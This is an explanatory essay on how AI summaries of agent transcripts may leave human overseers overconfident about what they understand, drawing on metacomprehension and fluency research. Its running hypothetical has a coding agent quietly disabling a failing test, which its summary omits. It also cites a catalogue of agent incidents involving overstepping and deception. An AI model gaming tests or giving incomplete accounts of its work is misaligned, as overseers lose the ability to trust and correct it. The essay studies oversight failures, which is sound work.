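# Whether AI summaries leave overseers overconfident about what they understand

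## What it means to be overconfident about a summarised source

An overseer is a person who must decide whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. Overseers increasingly base that decision on an AI summary, which is a language model's shorter account of a source such as a research paper, a long document, or the full record of an AI agent's actions. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser.) They then have to judge how well they understand a source they haven't read. Psychologists call a reader's judgement of their own understanding metacomprehension. The reader is overconfident when that judgement exceeds what a test of understanding shows.

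In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly billing job keeps failing and to fix it. The agent works for six hours and leaves a record of 400 steps. The next morning, the engineer opens a one-page AI summary of that record. According to the summary, the job was running out of time, the agent raised the time limit and made a slow query faster, and every test that ran has passed. The engineer reads the page twice, understands every sentence, and approves the change. Everything on the page is true, but it omits that at step 212 the agent switched off a test that had failed on every attempt. That test checked whether customers with two accounts get two invoices. If asked, the engineer would say she understood what the agent had done, even though she doesn't know about the disabled test.

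### Why overseers read summaries

The engineer could have read that one record, but nobody could read all of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, which is only one or two in every thousand transcripts. After automated filtering and AI summarisation, people at the company read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in two thousand. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that when Anthropic searched its past records for models that had reached the open internet, it scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and used its own models to work out what had happened. Reading those 9.2 million at a minute each would take one person more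 than seventy years of full-time work.

Even a single record of an agent's work can be too much for a willing reader. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the arguments it passes to them, its plans and its exchanges with other components. This material is long and dense, and it piles up faster than people can review it. Overseers also have an incentive to skip the checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reconstructing the intended behaviour of a change, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more effort than clicking approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, on colleagues who increasingly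 depend on models "even to perceive the world".

Research on this general difficulty is called scalable oversight. It develops methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues give two standard definitions of the problem. In 2016 Dario Amodei and co-authors defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and in 2022 Samuel Bowman and co-authors defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Overseers may therefore lack either time or skill. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains three of the main proposals. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. In recursive reward modelling, people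 hand parts of the judging to trained models, in a hierarchy that ultimately relies on human judgement. In process supervision, the feedback covers the intermediate steps of reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* considers it premature to rank the three for agents in real use, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

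Summaries are simpler than debate, and the companies already use them every week. They save time, and they may make up for some of the overseer's missing skill by putting specialist work into plain words. But as with debate, the overseer is judging something other than the source.

### Four judgements that sound alike

An engineer who says "I understand" could mean several things, and studies of AI-assisted work often treat an answer about one of them as evidence about another.

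| Judgement | In the engineer's case | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand the summary" | She knows what is on the page | Questions about the page |
| "I understand the source" | She knows what the agent did in its 400 steps | Questions about the full record |
| "The AI is right" | The repair is sound | An independent check of the repair |
| "I did this task well" | Her review was good enough to approve on | The errors she found, set against the errors there were |

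Any of these can be accurate while another is badly wrong. Suppose the test that the agent switched off was itself faulty, so the repair is sound. The engineer is then correct that the AI is right, but still mistaken about how well she knows what it did. A colleague might read all 400 steps, understand each one, and still approve a bad repair because the fault lies in how the billing database rounds its figures, which he has never had reason to learn.

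An overseer can sometimes reach a sound verdict without understanding the work. Someone who cannot follow a mathematical proof, but has seen a proof-checking program accept it, has good grounds for believing it. Bodkin and colleagues hold that approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless, which seems too strong where a trustworthy check like this exists. But much agent work has no such check, and there a sound verdict depends on the overseer's comprehension.

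An AI summary can strongly affect what readers believe even when they distrust it. *First Impressions* (2026) studied how the placement of AI summaries affects their influence. Participants ranked the summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted, yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. A warning label meant to lower trust would have had little effect on these participants, who already trusted the summaries less than the reviews. They were weighing reviews, however, and overseers of agents may behave differently.

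People can also become more confident that they did a task well without doing it any better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were rating their own checking, so the result doesn't show whether they thought they understood the agent's record any better.

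Overconfidence also differs from plain ignorance. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". A team that knows this about itself can compensate by running more tests or asking someone who does understand, but an overconfident team sees no reason to. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that mandated human oversight can provide false assurance when reviewers cannot perform the checking function, and the problem is worse when the reviewers are falsely assured too. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee describes days when everything breaks, and then "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." One person's remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a sense of being on top of things can last until something tests it.

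### What a fair test has to ask

The engineer would score ten out of ten on questions drawn from the summary, because she knows why the job failed, what the agent changed and how the tests came out. A researcher who gave her only those questions would conclude that her confidence was well founded. To find out whether she overestimates her understanding of the source, the researcher has to test her on the full record and first ask, "How many of ten questions about the full record could you answer?" If the researcher asks only how well she understood, she will naturally answer about the summary, and any later shortfall will be partly due to the vague question.

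Research on ordinary reading shows that how well people seem to judge their own understanding depends on the test questions. In *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2019) had 120 undergraduates read six explanatory texts, on subjects such as volcanoes and ice ages, and predict after each one how many items they would get right on a five-item test. The students then took two tests on every text. The memory test asked for details stated in a single sentence, such as how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the Pacific. The inference test asked about things the text only implied, such as where a volcano is least likely to occur. Students who had heard nothing about the kind of test made predictions that tracked their memory scores better than their inference scores. Students told to expect questions about connections between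 ideas showed the opposite pattern, so readers can change what they are judging if they know what they will need.

An overseer mostly needs inference. Whether a change could ever skip an invoice is seldom a sentence in anybody's record.

A quiz can fairly cover material that the summary left out on purpose, such as step 212, because overconfidence depends on how the engineer's predicted score compares with her actual one. If she had predicted three out of ten and scored three, she would be ignorant of most of the record but not overconfident. The questions should still bear on the decision to approve, since a quiz on the order in which the agent opened its files would make any summary look bad.

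METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and practised some deception. The agent did not take effective steps to erase the evidence from its transcripts in any of them, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. That zero may be an undercount, because an incident that left no evidence would be hard to catalogue. For the incidents METR does list, an overseer could have found the evidence in the source transcripts.

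### Bias, calibration and gamma

Suppose a reader predicts a score for each of several sources and then takes a test on each. Researchers compare the predictions with the scores in more than one way. The simplest measure is bias:

bias = mean judged score − mean actual score

A positive bias means overconfidence and a negative bias means underconfidence (Noushad, Van Gerven and de Bruin, 2024, *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention*). Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a reader who guesses their score three points too high on half the texts and three too low on the rest has a bias of zero. Noushad and colleagues therefore also describe absolute accuracy, which is the size of the gap between the guessed and actual scores, regardless of direction.

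Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the rate of being right. When a well-calibrated overseer gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) names two tools for measuring calibration. A calibration curve plots the rate of correct answers against stated confidence. A Brier score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

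Relative accuracy sets the overall level aside. It concerns whether a reader can tell the texts he or she understood better from those understood worse, and the usual index is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. Take every possible pair of texts. Let C be the number of pairs that the predictions and the scores rank in the same order, and D the number that they rank in opposite orders; ties drop out. Then:

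gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is +1 when the two orders match on every pair, 0 when they have no association, and −1 when they are reversed on every pair. Averages across studies are near 0.25.

In an invented example, an overseer reads AI summaries of five agent runs. For each run, she predicts how many of ten questions about the full record she could answer, and then she takes the test.

| Run | Predicted | Actual |
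|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 3 |

Her predictions average 7 and her scores average 5, so her bias is +2. The five runs make ten pairs, and she puts eight of them in the right order. She gets the other two wrong, ranking A above B when she knew B better, and C above D when she knew D better. Gamma is therefore (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6. She ranks the runs fairly well but is overconfident on all five.

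Suppose the overseer opens the full record whenever she expects to answer fewer than six questions out of ten. Based on her predictions, she opens only the record of run E. Based on her actual scores, she should have opened C, D and E. If she had taken two points off every prediction, her gamma would still be 0.6, but her bias would be zero and she would have opened exactly those three. A different overseer with the same scores predicts 4, 3, 6, 5 and 7 for runs A to E. His bias is also zero, but his gamma is −1, and under the same rule he opens A, B and D and skips C and E, the two records he understands least. With a fixed rule like this one, bias mostly affects how many records an overseer opens, and relative accuracy affects whether they are the right ones.

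Griffin and colleagues point out that gamma ignores how large the differences are. The overseer's two reversed pairs each differ by a single point on the test, yet they count as much as a reversal of six points would. Partly for this reason, Griffin and colleagues based their main analyses on the Pearson correlation. For the five runs above, the Pearson correlation is 0.8 and gamma is 0.6, so a value of one index does not translate directly into the other. Gamma is also unstable with so few texts, because putting one more pair in the right order would raise it from 0.6 to 0.8. An average over many readers is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

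### From the source to the missed error

The engineer reads a summary of a source, feels that she understands the source, decides whether to check it, and then catches or misses an error. Her summary left out the switched-off test, but it was clear enough that she felt she knew the record, and she relied on that feeling to decide whether to open it. A problem at one of these stages does not always lead to a missed error. If the company requires a full reading of one change in ten, whatever the reviewer thinks, her overconfidence cannot prevent that reading, though it may make her skim. And if the summary had happened to mention step 212, overestimating how well she knew the other 399 steps might have done no harm that day.

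## How accurately people judge their understanding of what they read

An engineer who feels she already understands an agent's record may not open it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have measured how accurate this feeling is in readers, mostly by testing students on short texts. Readers are only a little better than chance at telling which texts they understood well and which they understood badly. The evidence on whether they overrate their understanding overall is more mixed.

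### The standard experiment

Most of this research follows a procedure that Maki and Berry introduced in 1984 and Glenberg and Epstein in 1985. Participants read several texts and either rate how well they understood each one or predict how well they will do on a test of it. They then take the tests, and the researcher averages relative accuracy across the group.

Maki and Berry's participants read a chapter of an introductory psychology textbook. Glenberg and Epstein used 15 short expositions on a variety of topics. For each text, they showed the reader its main principle, asked how confident she was that she could use it to judge an inference, and then gave her an inference to accept or reject. The results of both studies appear in a later paper by Glenberg and Epstein (1987), *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*. On an immediate test, Maki and Berry's readers did slightly better than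 chance for the first half of the chapter and no better than chance for the second. Glenberg and Epstein ran three experiments in 1985, and in none of them did the correlation between confidence and performance differ significantly from zero. (They call this correlation "calibration", but in the terms used here it is relative accuracy.)

An older experiment is closer to an overseer's job because its participants read to find faults. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) put contradictions between adjacent sentences and told readers to search for them. Some readers missed a contradiction and still rated their comprehension as high. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of a three-paragraph text.

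On average, people judge how well they understood a text only slightly better than chance. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined 94 studies and found a mean relative accuracy of 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.26). Accuracy varied with readers' level of education, whether they had practice texts, when they made their predictions and the format of the questions. A 2022 meta-analysis of 115 studies and 15,889 participants, led by Chunliang Yang, found a mean of 0.178 for readers who had no special help, according to Beijing Normal University's *BNU Researchers published their research results in Review of Educational Research*.

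### Choosing which texts to reread

When a reader's confidence and score both differ between two texts, the chance that she scored higher on the one she felt more confident about is (1 + gamma) / 2. A gamma of 0.24 therefore means a 62% chance and a gamma of 0.178 a 59% chance, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversion is rough for the pooled figures, because some studies report gamma and others the Pearson correlation.

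Suppose a reader has finished twenty texts and has time to reread five. If she picks five at random, she will on average include 1.25 of the five she understood least. If she picks the five she feels least sure of, she will include about two and miss the other three, assuming a relative accuracy of 0.24 and scores that roughly follow a bell curve. According to Griffin and colleagues, the practical harm of poor relative accuracy is that readers fail to restudy what they have understood badly.

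A person's general level of confidence is somewhat more informative than their confidence about a particular text. In Glenberg and Epstein's 1987 experiment, participants with higher average confidence also had higher average scores, with correlations of 0.51 on the first day and 0.37 on the second. Some people correctly expect to do well on tests. A manager could therefore learn something from how confident each of her reviewers is overall, even if none of them can tell her which records they misread.

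Reviewers who can accurately judge their own understanding would be hard to find. Participants' gammas, which measure how well their confidence matched their performance across texts, correlated at −0.03 between the two days, so those who judged themselves well on the first day had no advantage on the second. Their confidence was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.84. Each gamma came from only 16 texts, with one question per text, so the study could have missed a modest lasting difference between people.

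### How readers arrive at a judgement

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that, in many situations, people infer how well they have understood something, even though the judgment feels like direct knowledge. On this view, readers estimate their understanding from various cues, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how reliable those cues are.

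Griffin and colleagues separate two broad kinds of cues that readers use to judge their understanding. Heuristic cues are available whether or not readers have followed the text. They include readers' interest in the topic, their familiarity with it, their belief that they are good at this kind of task, and the length of the text or the size of the type. Other cues come from the experience of reading, such as how much readers can recall, how easily the reading went (which can also mislead), or whether a conclusion confused them.

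Cues from experience can mislead too, because readers represent a text in more than one way at once. Griffin and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist Walter Kintsch. A text might read, "The heating comes on when the sensor reads below 18 degrees. The sensor hangs beside the window." At the surface level, the reader remembers the words themselves. At the level Kintsch calls the textbase, she remembers what each statement means. She may also build a situation model, a mental model of what the text describes, by connecting the statements with one another and with what she already knows. A reader with a good situation model can work out that opening the window in January may turn on the heating in a warm room, which is not in either sentence.

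A reader who can recite both sentences can expect to answer a memory question, such as where the sensor hangs. But she could recite them without having connected them, so reciting them is a poor guide to whether she could explain an unexpectedly high heating bill. To predict that, she needs a cue from the situation model, such as whether she can explain to herself how the system would behave on a cold day.

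Readers tend not to judge their understanding by their situation model, the mental model they build of what a text describes. Thiede and others (2010, cited by Griffin and colleagues) asked readers what they had based their judgements on. Most relied on superficial features or on how much they remembered, and they predicted their comprehension test results less accurately than readers who relied on their situation model. In 2014, Jaeger and Wiley found that readers who reported using situation-model cues better predicted their results on inference tests but not on memory tests. This is good evidence for the theory, because readers who were simply more self-aware should have predicted both kinds of test better. However, the readers chose their own cues, so the comparison alone can't prove that switching cues would help a given person.

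The theory also explains why people judge themselves much better once they have tried a question. In the 1987 experiment, participants rated their confidence again after answering. These ratings had a mean gamma of 0.42 for texts on music and 0.36 for texts on physics, compared with close to zero before the question. Trying to answer had given them a cue that reading had not. Their predictions for the next question about the same principle were again no better than chance, although the benefit had carried over in the 1985 study.

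### When the reader is an expert

Overseers often know a great deal about the field they supervise, which might help them judge their own understanding. Glenberg and Epstein tested this in their 1987 experiment. They recruited people who had taken at least two university courses in physics or in music theory. Each person read 32 one-paragraph texts, half on physics and half on music. For each text, they rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and judged whether an inference from it was true or false.

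Mean gamma was 0.20 over all 32 texts, but only 0.06 within the music texts and 0.02 within the physics texts. Glenberg and Epstein suspected that participants were rating their own expertise in each field rather than their understanding of each text. A physics student knows that she will do better on physics than on music, so she gives the physics texts higher ratings. This helps her predict her scores across a set that mixes both fields, but doesn't help her identify which physics text she has misunderstood.

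To test the idea, the researchers used the number of courses each person had taken to calculate one confidence rating for all the music texts and one for all the physics texts. These ratings contained no information about how anyone had read a particular text, yet their mean gamma was 0.22, about the same as for the readers' own ratings. Within a field, readers had felt more confident about topics that seemed familiar, but familiarity did not improve the predictions either. Similarly, an overseer who supervises database agents and network agents may know that she is stronger on databases but have little idea which of ten database records she has got wrong.

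Glenberg and Epstein also concluded that self-judgement gets worse with expertise. Their equation predicted a gamma of about 0.32 on the physics texts for a reader with no physics courses, and 0.02 for a reader with the average number, which was between two and three. In *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension*, Jee, Wiley and Griffin (2006) count more than a hundred citations of this claim and argue that the data never supported it. The original analysis found that physics courses were related to gamma differently on the physics texts than on the music texts. Music courses showed no such pattern. The analysis did not test whether the relation between physics courses and gamma on the physics texts differed from zero.

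Jee and colleagues then ran their own version with baseball, a subject on which students' knowledge varies widely. Ninety-eight undergraduates read five texts of about 400 words on topics such as bunting and corked bats, predicted how many of five short-answer questions they would get right on each, and took the tests. They also completed a 45-item quiz on baseball. Those who knew more about baseball understood the texts better and predicted higher scores, but their relative accuracy was no better or worse. The correlation between knowledge and relative accuracy was −0.076, which is indistinguishable from zero.

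The more knowledgeable readers' predictions came closer to their scores in absolute terms, with a correlation of 0.25. This doesn't necessarily mean they judged their understanding better. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* that the size of the gap between prediction and score depends partly on the score. Someone who always predicts four out of five will seem insightful if they happen to score four.

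Tests that allow guessing create a similar problem for relative accuracy. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2022), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, raise the concern that guessing on multiple-choice tests affects low performers more than high performers. A weak student who rightly says she doesn't know an answer, and then guesses correctly, looks like a bad judge of her own knowledge. This may partly explain older findings that good learners also judge themselves well.

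Hu and colleagues therefore used only tests in which people had to recall the answer. Across 13 studies with 2,406 participants, those who remembered more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember (a correlation of −0.10). They had remembered many items they expected to forget. In a further experiment with 481 people, the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated their scores by 32 percentage points and the highest-scoring quarter underestimated theirs by 13. Some of that contrast will appear whenever researchers group people by score, because the bottom group will include people who had bad luck on the day. Participants studied word pairs, word lists and images, so these results are only indirect evidence about understanding a text.

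Reading skill may help people judge their understanding even where subject knowledge does not. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008), in *Individual Differences, Rereading, and Self-Explanation*, found that after a single reading, people with weaker reading skills or less working memory were worse at judging which texts they had understood. They caught up after a second reading. Griffin and colleagues suggest that following a text and monitoring one's understanding compete for the same mental capacity. Experts who read easily in their own field ought to have capacity to spare for monitoring, but the baseball fans apparently did not benefit from it.

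None of these participants was an expert in the way that a senior engineer is. The closest evidence on working professionals that Glenberg and Epstein mention is a 1965 study by Oskamp, in which trained clinical psychologists read case studies and were greatly overconfident in the predictions they then made. But they were judging their predictions about patients, which is different from judging how well they had understood the case studies. On present evidence, an overseer with expertise can be expected to understand more of what she reads, but her expertise gives her little help in finding the parts she has misunderstood.

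### Short tests and similar texts

Some researchers think the standard experiment makes readers look worse at judging their understanding than they are. *Metacomprehension*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that the most common method may limit the accuracy it measures, and presents evidence that people reach high accuracy with a different method. Wiley, Griffin and Thiede (2005), in *Putting the Comprehension in Metacomprehension*, focus on the experimental materials. Remembering a text differs from understanding it, and readers may mean something different by "understanding" than the researcher who wrote the test.

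Short tests may be one reason that readers' ratings of their own understanding predict their scores poorly. Glenberg and Epstein's experiments used a single true-or-false question per text, so a reader who understood nine-tenths of a text could still be asked about the other tenth. Glenberg and Epstein partly answered this objection by showing that the ratings participants gave after the question predicted the same scores well, so the scores can't have been mere noise. But by then participants knew which part of the text the question was about. A single question may therefore be a fair test of the later ratings but not of the earlier ones.

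A standard formula gives an idea of how much a weak test could hide:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test)

Reliability here is the correlation between two equally good tests on the same texts. With a reliability of 0.5, a reader with perfect insight would show a correlation of only about 0.71, and a measured 0.24 would correspond to a true value of about 0.34. With a reliability of only 0.25, the true value would still be just 0.48. Better tests would probably raise the published averages, but if readers judged their understanding well, only a very unreliable test would produce a figure as low as 0.24.

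The choice of texts, by contrast, may inflate the averages. Most experiments use texts on unrelated topics, such as volcanoes, antibiotics and monetary policy, and readers can often judge which they understood better by how much they already knew about each topic. Two experiments with 363 undergraduates compared varied sets like these with sets of similar texts, one from a single branch of psychology and the other from a biology textbook. Relative accuracy was near its usual level for the varied sets and significantly lower for the similar ones, with a mean correlation of 0.09 for the biology excerpts.

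Low accuracy on similar texts is not a flaw in the measurement if similar texts are what people have to read. An overseer who reviews forty runs by one coding agent on one company's software probably resembles the biology students more than the people who read about volcanoes and monetary policy. The 0.24 figure may therefore overstate how accurately she judges her own understanding.

### Overall confidence

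In the two experiments with 363 students, similarity between texts lowered relative accuracy but had no detectable effect on bias. Between 62 and 75 per cent of students in every group were overconfident, whether or not the texts they read were similar.

Other readers have been underconfident or close to accurate. Jee and colleagues' participants predicted an average of 2.5 correct answers out of 5 on the baseball texts and got 3.1, a bias of −0.6. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read an introduction to natural selection, a subject many people have heard of but few know well. Their confidence rose in line with what they learned. Warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence, but a test with feedback before reading improved their calibration.

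So reading an accessible account of a difficult subject does not necessarily make people overconfident. But the participants in those three experiments were judging their knowledge of what the text was meant to teach. An overseer who reads a summary needs to know how well she understands the source, which the summary may cover only in part.

### From students to overseers

Most of the participants in this research were undergraduates. They read explanatory texts, from a paragraph to about 1,200 words long, knowing that a test would follow, and they usually could not look back at the text afterward. An overseer may have to read hundreds of pages that were not written for readers, and she can reopen them at any time. She takes no test, but she may learn of a mistake months later when something fails.

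It is unclear whether these differences would put an overseer's relative accuracy above or below 0.24. Students who expect a test have a reason to monitor their understanding, and an overseer who expects only to click "approve" may monitor hers less. But she may also take more care than a student working for course credit, because a bad approval has consequences.

The explanation based on cues is more likely than the number to apply to overseers, who have no more direct access to their own understanding than students do. According to that explanation, someone who reads a summary is at a disadvantage compared with the students, who had read the text they were tested on and could take any confusing passage as a warning. Anyone who reached step 212 of the agent's record might well have wondered why a test had to be switched off, but the engineer read a summary that contained nothing puzzling.

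## Why easy text feels understood

The engineer's one-page summary was easy to read, and readers tend to take ease as a sign that they have understood. Psychologists call the felt ease of reading or thinking about something processing fluency. Several experiments have found that people trust their own judgement more after a simplified account of science than after a technical one. Few of them tested what people had understood, so it is hard to say whether the extra confidence was a mistake.

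### How ease turns into confidence

Easy text reads smoothly because its words are familiar and each sentence follows from the one before. Readers notice this ease, if only faintly, and attribute it to their own grasp of the subject rather than to the writer's skill. Because they feel they have understood, they stop looking for gaps.

People draw conclusions about themselves from how easy something felt. *Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) describes a 1991 experiment in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, despite having half as much evidence. They judged by how easily the examples came to mind, and six are easier to recall than twelve.

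Ease also affects how much work people think a task needs. In a 2008 experiment by Song and Schwarz, people who read a recipe in a hard-to-read typeface expected the dish to take more time and effort than people who read it in a clear typeface. Learners who control their own study time tend to spend less on items that feel easy. An overseer may likewise skip the full record because the summary was easy to read.

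A reader can sometimes correct the mistake of attributing a text's ease to her own understanding. Listeners tend to find speakers with foreign accents less credible, but they adjust for this when someone points out that accents are hard to follow. An overseer might likewise remind herself that the page is easy to read because a language model wrote it that way. However, Reber and Greifeneder call the evidence on such corrections mixed. People can keep judging that they have learned large-print material better even when they know that type size may mislead them.

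### When ease is a good cue

Readers are often right to rely on ease. A page about databases is easier to read for someone who knows databases, and she will probably understand it better than a colleague who struggles with it. Reber and Greifeneder think the feeling of knowing something is right more often than not. They point out that psychologists design experiments to produce errors, because errors reveal how a judgement works, so the published errors are not a fair sample of everyday judgements.

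According to their review, ease predicts later performance when it comes from the mental process the later task will need. Someone learning Spanish who sees "table" and "mesa" side by side will find the pair easy, but the exam will show her only "table". She predicts her result more accurately if she waits some time after studying, looks at the English word alone, and asks herself whether she could recall the Spanish one. In studies they cite, predictions made right after studying correlated at about 0.50 with later recall, and delayed predictions at about 0.90.

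Ease at one task can be a misleading guide to performance on another if the two rely on different enough processes. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) had people answer general-knowledge questions and predict whether they would later remember their answers. The faster an answer came, the more confident people were of remembering it. But the next day, they best remembered the answers they had been least confident of remembering.

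If an overseer finds a summary easy to read, she has probably understood the summary, and that may be all she needs if she only wants to know why the billing job failed. But ease is much weaker evidence that she understands the source. When an original document reads easily, either its subject is fairly simple or the reader knows a lot about it, and both are reasons for confidence. A summary can read easily whatever the subject, because its writer has taken out the hard parts.

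### Simplified science and the need for an expert

*The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012) tested whether simple wording makes laypeople forget how much they depend on experts. In two experiments, participants read arguments for causal medical claims. Some versions used many technical terms, and others replaced those terms with everyday words. After reading the easy versions, participants agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own verdicts and felt less need to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

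Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, because someone who can follow an argument is better placed to judge it. But following an argument does not show whether its premises are true, and the researchers had made up the claims in these experiments.

The effect also occurs with real journalism. For *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and three colleagues asked 73 German adults to advise an imaginary friend on health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Fradera (2017) reports in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* that each participant read four published articles with their origin hidden, two from popular outlets such as the tabloid *Bild* and two from publications for specialists. Participants found both kinds credible. After the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgments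 more and were less likely to want an expert's help, though they still did not feel certain.

The researchers suggest that a simplified account can leave readers feeling that they already have "a fairly complete picture" of the subject, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* (2016). That is very close to the engineer's mistake. But the experiment used real articles, and the popular ones may also have been livelier or more assertive, so easy wording is less clearly the cause here than in the 2012 experiments.

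A later paper from the same group, *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), describes the earlier effects as medium to large and tests whether they persist when readers already have an opinion. The 43 participants were German students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed climate change to a human activity, such as clearing forests, and two to a natural cause, such as changes in the sun. One text of each kind was easy and the other was full of technical terms and abbreviations. Participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7.

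| Rating after reading | Easy texts | Difficult texts | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in own judgement on present knowledge | 3.95 | 3.28 | 0.149 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 | 0.140 |
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 | 0.150 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 | 0.312 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the analysis has set the other factors aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. (Two sentences in the paper's results have the finding on experts the wrong way round, but the averages and the paper's discussion agree that easy texts reduced the wish for one.)

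All four differences came from the texts that matched what participants already believed. When a text contradicted their beliefs, they were wary whether it was easy or hard to read, with no detectable difference between the two. With 43 participants, the study could have missed a small effect for these texts. If the pattern holds for overseers, the riskiest summary is a clear one that reports what they were hoping for. The engineer's summary was of this kind, since she expected the agent to fix the billing job and read a plain account of how it had.

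The students also wrote letters explaining their verdicts. After a difficult text, about a third of those who gave reasons mentioned how hard it was to follow, but after an easy text, hardly anyone mentioned how easy it was. They recognized difficulty as a reason for doubt, while ease seems to have raised their confidence without their thinking of it as a reason.

### Simplified video summaries

A University of Cologne team led by Kai Kaspar ran the same kind of test with short animated videos. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), 179 students from outside psychology watched four videos of about two minutes, each summarizing a different psychological study. One group heard the original scientific abstracts, and the other heard plain-language summaries. Viewers of the plain versions rated them more comprehensible (5.68 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale) and more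 credible (5.16 against 4.56). They were also more confident that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11, a partial eta squared of 0.028).

In the experiment described in the University of Cologne's press release *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate their ability* (2025), viewers only rated how comprehensible the plain videos were, and nobody tested them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the videos improved their understanding, or whether their confidence rose by more than it should have. The press release nevertheless reports better understanding as a finding.

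The ratings are mixed evidence of overconfidence. Comprehensibility rose by 0.67 standard deviations and confidence in evaluating the study by only about 0.3, which does not suggest an excessive rise in confidence. Average confidence also stayed below the middle of the scale, so even viewers of the plain videos leaned towards doubting that they could evaluate the research. However, the plain videos left out details of the statistical methods that the technical versions included, so their viewers felt better able to evaluate a study after hearing less of the information they would need to do so. That omission matters little to a layperson who cannot follow a regression analysis, but it would matter a good deal to a specialist.

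The plain videos did not make viewers significantly more ready to decide without further information (3.14 against 2.92), nor did they reduce viewers' stated interest in reading the full paper or seeing more on the topic. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* cites a study by Kerwer and colleagues (2021) in which readers of plain-language summaries were more interested in the full article than readers of scientific abstracts were. People may feel less need of an expert and still be curious about the source, perhaps because they now expect to be able to follow it. This matters for oversight because a summary that leads the engineer to open the record has helped her, even if it also made her overconfident.

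### Knowing what something does and how it works

Readers can also overestimate their understanding of a mechanism because they know what it achieves. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works but become less confident when they have to. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain, participants rated their original understanding lower than they had at first.

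A general loss of confidence when faced with demanding questions can't explain the whole result, because participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. Later studies found the illusion in experts and children too.

Reber and Greifeneder suggest that ease is again responsible, because people can easily imagine what a device does and mistake this for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) offers the compatible explanation that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. When asked about a wireless speaker, "How does this work?" can be a question about radio waves or about which button pairs the speaker with a phone. Someone who knows which button to press may therefore think she also understands the radio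 waves.

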